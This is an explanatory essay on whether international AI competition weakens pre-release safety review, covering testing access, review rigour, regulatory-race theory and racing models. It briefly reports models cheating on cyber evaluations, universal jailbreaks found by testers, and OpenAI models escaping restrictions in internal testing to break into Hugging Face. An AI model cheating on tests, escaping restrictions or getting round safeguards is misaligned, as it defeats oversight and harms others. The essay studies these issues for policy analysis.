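# Does international competition weaken the safety review of advanced AI?

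## What a safety review of an AI model is, and how it can be weakened

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Before a company offers such a model to users, the company itself, a government body or an outside organisation normally examines it for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and often more than one of them takes part. This examination is called pre-release review. Government review is only a few years old. Britain's testing body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), began testing models before release between October 2023 and February 2024. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models by agreement with their makers. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed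 more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

Review takes time, and many politicians and executives in the United States believe that their country is in a race with China. Opponents of longer or stricter review often say that delay would let China catch up or win. This speed argument tends to merge the question of whether rivalry between countries makes review less rigorous with the question of whether less rigorous review would be worth it. Someone could believe that competition with China has cut testing short and that cutting it was right, so the two questions need separate evidence.

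### What a reviewer does

A reviewer first needs access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, the reviewer sends the model questions and reads its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of an answer, and lets the reviewer train the model further on their own examples. White-box access lets the reviewer inspect and alter all of the internals. The level of access matters because a model can have abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. If it refuses a question about growing a pathogen, the reviewer still doesn't know whether it could have answered. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with safeguards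 reduced or removed.

Reviewers then test the model for dangerous abilities. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and influence over people among the areas that AISI covers. AISI's cyber tests include simulated multi-step attacks, and in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of them from start to finish. In biology and chemistry, the worry is how much a model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

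Reviewers test the safeguards separately, by trying to get round them. A technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "within hours". OpenAI says that it dealt with them before the public release. Reviewers also test the model's behaviour, checking whether it deceives, cheats or oversteps its instructions when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. These results affect how far all the other results can be trusted, because a score that a model got by cheating is a poor measure of its ability. AISI has found cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations.

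Finally, the reviewer reports the results and someone decides what to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how evaluators should disclose results or how anyone should act on them. Often the developer fixes the problems the tests found and releases the model on schedule, but sometimes a government intervenes. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning of a report that described a way to bypass its safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and users regained access on 1 July. With GPT-5.6,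 OpenAI agreed to a government request to offer the model only to a small group of partners for about two weeks before releasing it.

### Six measures of rigour

Rigour here means how likely a review is to find a serious problem and get someone to act on it. Nobody can observe that likelihood directly, because a clean report can result from either a safe model or a poor search. Outsiders can roughly observe how long the review took, what it covered, how open it was, and how much access, independence and power to act the reviewers had.

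Testing time is the easiest part of a review to measure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, so they catch the obvious problems and have low confidence about the rest. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they get days where they once had weeks. But a longer review adds delay, and a developer may keep changing the model during a 20-day review, so the version tested is not quite the one users get.

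The scope of a review is the set of models, dangers and parts of a company that the reviewer examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that outside assessments up to December 2025 concentrated on the models and seldom covered a company's safeguards or safety culture. Timing also limits scope, because a review that starts shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm during internal testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped their restrictions during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies continuously. It describes two small early trials. In one, an evaluator spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in the other,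 a team spent six days at OpenAI after the break-in.

Most outside testers have only black-box access, and according to Axios they often share a single connection with a cap on its use. Testers may also be unable to check a developer's fixes. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. A developer may also decline to hand over the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not give AISI the model before its launch in September 2026, though it gave American bodies access.

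Reviewers have little independence when they need the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the nonprofit evaluator METR, told Axios that because companies open their models voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why testers get little time and limited access. Relying on developers for money raises the same problem. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the leading developers would fund, but Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* argues that this would place the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Government reviews can also lack independence. The Federation of American Scientists points out that under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that established the voluntary American review, one official both sets the threshold for review and decides which models meet it.

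Openness lets outsiders judge the other measures. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published safety documents often leave out the methods of outside evaluators and sometimes their names. The rules of a review can also be secret. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still described it as unreleased in mid-October.

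A reviewer's power can range from sending a private letter of advice to issuing a veto. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market.

A safety review can become much weaker without anyone abolishing it. A comparison of the first and fourth years of a hypothetical National Model Review illustrates this.

| Measure | Year one | Year four |
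|---|---|---|
| Time | 25 working days | 5 working days |
| Scope | Cyber, biology, safeguards, behaviour | Cyber and safeguards |
| Access | Version without safeguards, unlimited use | Finished product, capped use |
| Independence | Government staff | Government staff |
| Openness | Full report with methods | Notice that a review took place |
| Power to act | May delay release | May delay release |

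The agency has the same name, staff and legal power in both years. It may even complete more reviews in year four, because each takes less work. But it will rarely use its power to delay, because five days with a capped connection will rarely turn up a reason to. Nobody outside can tell from the notice whether the model was safe or the testing was too limited to find a problem. In real cases, the measures can move in opposite directions. A government that begins to hold back releases under unpublished rules has more power over them but is less open, and I don't think there is a formula for deciding whether its review became more rigorous.

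### Weaker rules, weaker practice and missing rules

A government can weaken review by changing the written rules, for instance by shortening a deadline or exempting a class of models. This is the easiest change to detect, because anyone can compare the old text with the new.

Review can also weaken in practice while the rules stay the same. Axios describes test windows getting shorter, which required no change in the law because no American law had set their length. Detecting such a change requires records of what reviewers were given in each case, and the developer often holds those records. Practice can also be stricter than the rules, so reading only the legal texts would mislead a reader about the American position. The June 2026 order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models, but the controls on Fable 5 followed ten days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration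 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now "voluntary" in name only.

Rules that a government never adopts are the hardest to observe. With no earlier text or practice for comparison, researchers can only guess what the government would have done without competitive pressure. Occasionally a discarded proposal is public. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes how the idea of an "FDA for AI" circulated in Washington for weeks before the order ruled it out. Even in this case, we can't tell from its rejection how much of the resistance came from fear of China and how much from a general dislike of regulation. In other cases, an official who expects to lose the argument never drafts the proposal. A count of repealed or loosened rules will therefore miss some of the effect of rivalry, possibly most of it.

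### How foreign rivalry could affect a reviewer

A developer can weaken a safety review by threatening to move its research, data centres or launches to a country with lighter review, if the government gives way to keep the jobs and tax revenue. The threat works only if the firm could actually move and moving would free it from the review. A rule that covers every model sold in a country, wherever its developer is based, gives a firm little reason to move unless it is also willing to give up its customers there.

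Politicians may also accept the speed argument without any firm making a threat. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, has said that reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks" and that a bloated bureaucracy would hurt America's chance of winning the AI race (Carvao, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, warns that the American limits on release threaten to hand Chinese rivals a victory. Officials' beliefs about the race can shorten a review even if those beliefs are wrong.

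A foreign release can also weaken later reviews. If a reviewer holds back a domestic model and a foreign company then releases one just as capable, the delay seems to have set the country back without protecting anyone, and the reviewer may hurry the next time. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 came out of its restricted preview and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. Kimi K3 generally fell short of the best American models, so American reviewers did not face this problem, but they would have if a stronger Chinese model had come out a few weeks earlier.

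These routes should produce different evidence. Threats to leave should lead to concessions to particular firms, and the speed argument should appear in speeches and in the stated purposes of laws. Embarrassment should lead to shorter reviews soon after a foreign release.

International competition is distinct from commercial rivalry between firms in one country. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and the Center for AI Safety describes them as racing intensely. Both would have reason to keep outside testing short even if China had no AI industry. The pressure on testers that Axios reports comes as American companies race one another to market, so it is poor evidence about rivalry between countries. The remedies also differ. A national rule that makes every domestic developer wait 20 days removes most of the advantage one could gain over another by skipping tests, but it doesn't slow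 developers abroad. In practice the two kinds of rivalry are hard to distinguish, partly because a company in a hurry for commercial reasons looks better in public if it cites the national interest.

### Why drug approval is the usual comparison

People on both sides of the debate over AI review compare it to the FDA's review of drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, urges governments to consider approval rules for frontier models. American law made approval before sale mandatory after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, so there are decades of experience to study. The FDA decides on each drug, and since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) it has worked to review deadlines in return for fees from industry. When an approved drug turns out to be dangerous, the FDA may require a stronger warning or the drug may leave the market, and either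 event is recorded with a date. The comparison is therefore also attractive for a practical reason, because researchers can test whether drugs approved in a hurry turned out to be dangerous more often. AI review is only a few years old, is mostly voluntary and has no comparable record of harms, so nobody can yet run the same test on it.

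## Three answers to whether rivalry weakens review

There is no record of harms to study, so people argue about AI review from theory, from older cases of competition between governments, and from what officials say. Some think rivalry with China weakens review, and that each country that loosens its review gives the next an excuse to do the same. Others think rivalry leaves review intact or even makes it stricter. A third group thinks review should be short or light in any case, because losing the lead to China would be worse than missing a dangerous model. The lead is the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's.

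### Rivalry weakens review

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this view. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls it "Regulation Sacrifice" when people believe that every extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by removing risks. Someone who believes this will put off rules until the country has won, and expect to deal with any problems afterwards.

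The belief can spread from one country to another. Suppose two countries each review new models for 20 days. If one cuts its review to 10 days, developers in the other have a 10-day disadvantage with every release, which gives their government a reason to cut as well. If it does, neither country has gained on the other, both release models after half the testing, and either could cut again. Researchers call this a race to the bottom when it leaves every government with weaker rules than it would have chosen on its own.

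A country may loosen its safety review even when its rival hasn't. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", defended Trump's decision to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not. But China had required security assessments of generative AI since July 2023, as Abiri points out, and one of them delayed Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot by about six months. The Chinese rules also cover political content, so they aren't a close match for American safety testing. Still, Sacks assumed that China didn't regulate AI, which was largely wrong.

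Abiri doesn't dispute that AI matters to national security. He asks whether giving up oversight would deliver the security its supporters promise, and identifies three premises that would all have to be true for it to do so.

Abiri thinks AI spreads too quickly for a burst of speed to produce a lasting lead, because methods get cheaper, researchers change jobs and many companies publish their models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. American private investment in AI was nearly twelve times China's in 2024. These figures don't show how many months ahead either country is now, because they are almost two years old and measure scores and spending, not time.

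Another premise is that rules slow developers enough to matter in the race. Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, which is confusing because the people who hold it believe the drag is high. His counterexamples come from regulators that learned to work quickly. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision in a "sandbox", and cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to about 9.9 months in the most recent period. But both examples compare a slow review with a faster one, and even a fast review delays a developer who would otherwise face none. The drug figures also don't show whether the faster reviews were as careful. Ernie Bot's six-month wait supports Abiri's argument against Sacks but weakens this one, because it is an example of rules slowing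 a developer.

The remaining premise is that a country gains more security by reaching the frontier first than it loses through hasty release. Abiri argues the opposite, that deregulation damages the security its supporters want to protect. He considers three periods, taken from the 2023 US Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Within about a year, Abiri expects cheap forgeries and cyberattacks, and the usual remedies for forgeries (labels showing where a video came from, disclosure by platforms, liability for harm) mostly depend on law. Over one to three years, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and a government that has dropped pre-release testing may not know which models can provide that help. Later, developers may build systems that match or exceed people in planning and strategy. It might be impossible to recall such a system if it misbehaved,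 so only the checks before release would offer protection.

The point about biological weapons is the strongest of these, because a country that releases a dangerous model also arms its own enemies. But rapid diffusion is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If a foreign company can match a model within months and let anyone download the result, a careful review at home protects the country only for those months. Abiri therefore wants countries to coordinate, but rivalry makes coordination harder.

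Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, argues that rivalry between the United States and China has already stalled talks on global AI governance. It says the rivalry has also affected other countries. France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for the large models that underlie products such as chatbots. Countries that depend on American or Chinese technology have become less keen on strict rules because they want to keep their access.

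It is harder to establish that rivalry is the cause. Abiri relies mostly on statements by officials and companies, and he also thinks technology companies play up the fear of China because they want less oversight. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) write that talk of a race may pressure developers to cut corners, or may give an excuse to developers who wanted to do so anyway. If it is mostly an excuse, those companies would look for another one when the rivalry ended.

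### Review survives rivalry

Trade scholars have encountered predictions of a race to the bottom before, usually about pollution or working conditions. The standard example is American company law. A company can register in any state and do business in all of them, so states loosened their rules to attract registration fees, and Delaware attracted the most companies. Critics of globalisation expected countries to loosen their rules in the same way. The political scientist David Vogel argued in 1995 that trade could instead push standards up, which he called the California effect.

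As Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, explain it, the California effect starts with a large, rich market that has strict rules. A foreign carmaker that wants to sell there has to build cleaner cars. Once it has paid for the redesign, it would rather build one kind of car than two. It also gains if its own government imposes the strict rule on competitors at home that haven't adapted, so it may join environmentalists in lobbying for one. Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make this likely:

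- The rule applies to the product itself rather than to the way a firm makes it.
- The strict market is large compared with the other country's.
- Compliance costs little compared with the value of access to the strict market.
- The other country's main export market has much stricter rules than its own.

The condition about products limits the theory considerably. Steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so a buyer abroad has no direct reason to care about the furnace. A review of a finished AI model before sale resembles a product rule. Rules about what developers do with a model internally, such as the tests during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, are closer to process rules, and the California effect gives much less reason to expect process rules to spread.

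Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School thinks the European Union can set standards for the whole world, even if other governments never change their laws. She calls this the Brussels effect. According to *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), it requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and a willingness to make those rules strict. The rules must also target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, who stay in Europe wherever a company puts its headquarters, rather than capital, which can leave. Finally, the company must be better off following one standard everywhere than running different versions for different markets, perhaps because separate versions are technically impossible or too expensive.

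AI models only partly meet this last condition. The American controls on Claude Fable 5 targeted only foreign nationals, but every user lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. However, a company can launch in America first and in Europe a month later. A European requirement for 20 days of testing before sale would then delay only the European launch. Users elsewhere would benefit if the company preferred a single launch date, or if the tests revealed a flaw that it then fixed everywhere. Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI".

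In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997), the legal scholar Richard Revesz uses pollution rules in American states to question whether competition between governments does harm. He first compares a state to a seller of the right to locate there. People generally welcome competition between sellers, so he asks why competition between states should be different. He then turns to a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which states compete for investment by choosing a tax on capital and a pollution standard. A looser standard attracts investment, which raises wages, but it also dirties the air that residents breathe.

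Suppose a slightly tighter standard would cost each resident $200 a year in wages. Residents gain from tightening if they value the cleaner air at more than $200. A state that serves its residents keeps adjusting the standard until the value they place on a further improvement equals the wages they would lose. Oates and Schwab show that this is also the best outcome for society as a whole, so competition does no damage in their model.

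Revesz accepts that this result depends on the assumptions. Competition can produce too little regulation if a firm has enough market power to extract a lax standard, or too much if a state has market power and holds out for a strict one. A central government would not necessarily improve matters by setting the standard itself, because the states could compete over taxes or other rules instead.

Revesz makes an exception for pollution that crosses borders. The state with the factory keeps the jobs but sends part of the harm to its neighbours, so it allows too much pollution. This exception matters for AI because a dangerous model crosses borders more easily than smoke does. Suppose a lighter review would bring a country $10 billion in benefits and cause $15 billion in expected harm, of which $6 billion falls at home. The country would gain a net $4 billion by loosening its review, while the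 world as a whole would lose $5 billion. Revesz's theory therefore gives some support to the people who worry about rivalry.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks that people who predict a race to the bottom greatly underestimate large states. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he argues that the governments of the largest markets set the rules and others follow. When those governments agree, they can raise standards worldwide, as the United States and the European Union did in finance after the crises of the 1990s. When they disagree and a change would be costly at home, each keeps its own rules and looks for allies, which is what the United States and the European Union did over genetically modified food. Bradford, by contrast, expects companies to follow the stricter of two equally powerful regulators even while the governments disagree. If we count China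 as a large market too, Drezner's theory suggests separate American, European and Chinese systems of AI review rather than a general slide towards the weakest.

Vogel, Revesz and Drezner write about governments that compete for factories, capital or exports. Their arguments help to answer whether developers can play countries off against each other. They are much less useful for judging whether officials who fear military defeat will hurry their own reviewers, because having a large market does not ease that fear. Vogel and Kagan also acknowledge that fear of lost competitiveness can keep standards lower than citizens want, even while standards are rising and even if the fear is mistaken.

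The first of two further arguments that fit AI more closely is that buyers may prefer models they can trust. Arbel and Tokson want the United States to lead by offering the most capable, safest and most reliable AI, and they note that users don't always choose the most capable system. A bank that has to answer for its mistakes might well pay more for a model that outsiders have tested. But buyers mostly notice the failures that hurt them. The bank will find out if a model makes arithmetic errors, but it may never notice or care that the same model can help someone grow a pathogen.

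Fear of foreign enemies can also lead a government to examine its own companies' models more closely. The Trump administration came to office promising to remove barriers to AI, yet its June 2026 order singles out models with advanced cyber abilities for review. Rivalry also made that review shorter. Trump pulled an earlier draft in May, saying he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the draft let developers give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners, and that the final order reduced this to 30.

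### Losing the lead is the greater danger

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the White House argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it called for cutting "red tape". Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He has also warned that if America pauses to work on safety, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

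Abiri sets out much of the more careful argument behind the slogans before attacking it. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres and scarce chips, so a country that is ahead can attract the money to stay ahead. If AI systems become good at improving themselves, a small lead could grow quickly. Safety research may also depend on the lead, because researchers need the most advanced models to learn how those models fail. Once they find a technique that works, rivals can copy it without having slowed down themselves. And if someone is going to build extremely powerful AI, supporters would much rather a democracy did it first. People who take the dangers seriously can find this persuasive. Amodei warned of grave threats from AI in his 2023 testimony, and in the same testimony he argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

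The argument does not depend on a permanent lead either. A few months with a better model might be enough to find and fix weaknesses in banks and power grids before an enemy learned to exploit them. Abiri grants that the sacrifice could be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits of this kind.

Arbel and Tokson reply that the race has no finish line and that speeding up one side's development can help the other. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, showed that letting a model reason at length before answering could greatly extend its abilities. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that successfully used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories and manufacturing skill, which a rival can't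 download. Arbel and Tokson also expect diminishing returns to limit AI that improves itself. If that forecast is wrong, the argument for speed becomes much stronger.

Some opponents of licensing, under which a developer would need government permission to release a model, worry more about their own government than about China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, called the June 2026 order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex", even though it stops short of licensing. Lennett reports that Thierer fears open-ended orders will let officials extend their control from security to other parts of AI development, including content. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, reportedly dismissed the May draft as "just something doomers wanted", a judgement about how dangerous AI is. Objections like these would apply even if China had no AI industry,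 so when they succeed, they are poor evidence of how rivalry affects review.

When Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth came close to accepting both that rivalry weakens safety checks and that weaker checks are justified. He was talking about military use, but the same reasoning would justify a shorter review before release. Abiri could agree with him about the pressure and still think that weaker checks are the wrong response.

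The disagreement between them is about costs and benefits. Let *p* be the extra chance that a shorter review misses a serious flaw and *H* the harm that the flaw would do. Let *q* be the amount by which the time saved lowers the chance of losing the lead, and *L* the harm of losing it. The shorter review is worthwhile if

*q* × *L* > *p* × *H*.

Suppose that cutting a review by 15 days raises the chance of missing a serious flaw by one percentage point, and that losing the lead to China would be ten times as bad as missing the flaw. The cut is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the lead by more than a tenth of a percentage point. So anyone who thinks that losing the lead would be a catastrophe can accept a good deal of weakening. But this calculation assumes that China doesn't respond. If China also speeds up by 15 days, the reduction in the chance of losing the lead falls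 to roughly zero, and both countries are left with the extra risk.

### Where the views part

Most of the dispute comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer.

- Do time limits make a review worse? Abiri treats the FDA's faster reviews as a success. If drugs that the agency approved in a hurry more often turned out to be dangerous, his example would support the people who fear hurried AI testing, and it would undermine his claim that speed and safety go together.

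- Do governments undercut one another? Vogel and Drezner give reasons to expect large countries to keep or raise their standards. Rising standards wouldn't settle the matter, however, because they might have risen further without foreign competition.

- Has this happened in AI? Speeches about China are easy to find. It is harder to find a review that became shorter, narrower or less open because of China, when commercial hurry and a general dislike of regulation could have produced the same change.

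- How much of the lead does a review cost? A developer can go on training its next model while reviewers test the current one, so a 20-day delay in release need not mean a 20-day loss of lead. If the real cost is a few days, even someone who greatly fears China has little reason to cut the testing short. If it is several months and the rival is close behind, the speed argument is much harder to dismiss.

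## Models of why racing rivals cut safety

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models in which each rival can go faster by being less careful. These models help work out what must be true for rivalry to make anyone cut safety, and whether it makes sense for one side to hold itself to a higher standard alone. They contain no evidence about real reviews.

The usual starting point is *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. It models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster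 for everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference because only the winner builds the AI.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### Why the leader cuts its safety

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win. The follower then gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Or the follower can overtake. It starts *D* behind, so it has to set its own safety slightly below *s* − *D*, and it then expects slightly less than *s* − *D*. Overtaking doesn't pay if

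*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, capped at 1, which matches the paper's formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower would have to drop to *s* = 0.2 to win. That would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). At *e* = 1 the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so the leader has to drop to *s* = 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader takes full precautions. The leader wins in every case, as it would if both teams took full precautions, so competition in this example adds risk without changing who wins.

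The teams can reach these numbers in small steps. If both start at full safety with *e* = 0.5, the follower can overtake by cutting its safety to just below 0.8. The leader then cuts its own slightly to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and this continues until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues don't mention that, when *e* is below 1, some lower levels of safety are also stable. With *e* = 0.5, for example, the follower could sit at 0 and the leader at 0.2, and neither would gain by changing its level alone. But a follower with no precautions would rather lose than win, so its threat to overtake isn't very believable. That makes *D*/*e* the sensible choice, though it is also the most optimistic.

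### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even their own. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
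| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Two teams in that position take full precautions, because a small cut in safety would change the winner too rarely to be worth the risk. Once they can see each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has a reason to cut safety. This is a problem for proposals that reviewers publish detailed test results, because rivals could learn from them how close they are.

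Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

### Adding a reviewer

The model has no reviewer, so this example extends it by adding one. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the reviewer can measure a team's safety and forbid any level below a minimum.

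| Minimum safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 for the leader only | Follower | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.8 for the leader only | Follower | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 for both | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.8 for both | Leader | 1.0 | 0% |

If only the leader must meet a minimum safety level of 0.5, the follower can win with safety just under 0.3. Winning this way is worth about 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the follower overtakes. The country that introduced the rule loses the race, and the world is in more danger than it was without the rule. In this case, the model supports the speed argument.

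If a stricter rule holds the leader to a safety level of 0.8, the follower still overtakes, but it only needs to cut its own level to just under 0.6 and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. The leader's country is still worse off by its own measure, because its expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

When the safety minimum covers both teams, the follower can't overtake the leader by being less careful. The minimum slows both teams equally, so the more capable team stays ahead and can be safer than the rule requires without losing its lead. A minimum on the follower alone would work equally well, because the leader was cutting safety only to keep the follower from overtaking it. So if China's own rules made its developers more careful, American developers would have less reason to hurry.

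The effect of a safety minimum that applies only to the leader depends heavily on the size of the lead. A leader ahead by 0.4 would choose a safety level of 0.8 anyway, so a minimum of 0.8 would change nothing. A leader ahead by only 0.05 wins with a safety level of 0.1 when there are no rules. Under the same one-sided minimum, it loses to a follower with a safety level of about 0.75, but its expected payoff rises from 0.1 to about 0.375. The model therefore supports the speed argument only if the lead is moderate or a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

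In practice, a reviewer can't measure *s* directly. Governments also can't impose a minimum on a foreign developer that stays out of their market, and a minimum shared between countries would depend on each government believing that the other enforced it.

### When rivals can watch each other

In the 2016 model, each team decides once, so no team can slow down and see whether its rivals follow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g*, below a firm's top speed of 1. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research and institutions, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can race at full speed forever or pace themselves, with the leader moving no faster than safety does.

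Whether permanent racing or permanent pacing is stable depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *λ* roughly the average danger per unit of time if both firms keep racing from the point where AI and safety are level. Permanent pacing is unstable if *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and permanent racing is unstable if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*. Between these two values, either can be stable.

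With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At *λ* = 0.9 both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down against a rival that always races only gives up its lead. At *λ* = 1.1 even that firm gains by slowing down for a while. Rivals can therefore hold back without an agreement if the shared danger is large enough and they recognise it.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees its rival's models only when they are released, after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of danger, firms then keep pacing themselves only if the lag is short. The embedded assessments described earlier could shorten the lag, so they would be useful even if they never found a flaw.

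Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster is certain. But faster detection doesn't always help. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

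In these results, knowing whether a rival has slowed down lets a firm respond in kind. They need not contradict the 2016 finding that information is dangerous, because that finding concerns how capable a rival is, which a leader can use to judge how little safety it can get away with. A reviewer could in principle confirm that a company had slowed down without publishing how good its models were.

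### One side pauses and the other doesn't

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 2016 model to two states. Each state either races towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make the technology safe. A pause is much more drastic than a review, but this model allows a disaster to be worse than losing the race by any amount, whereas in the 2016 model it is at most as bad as losing. If a disaster is bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest.

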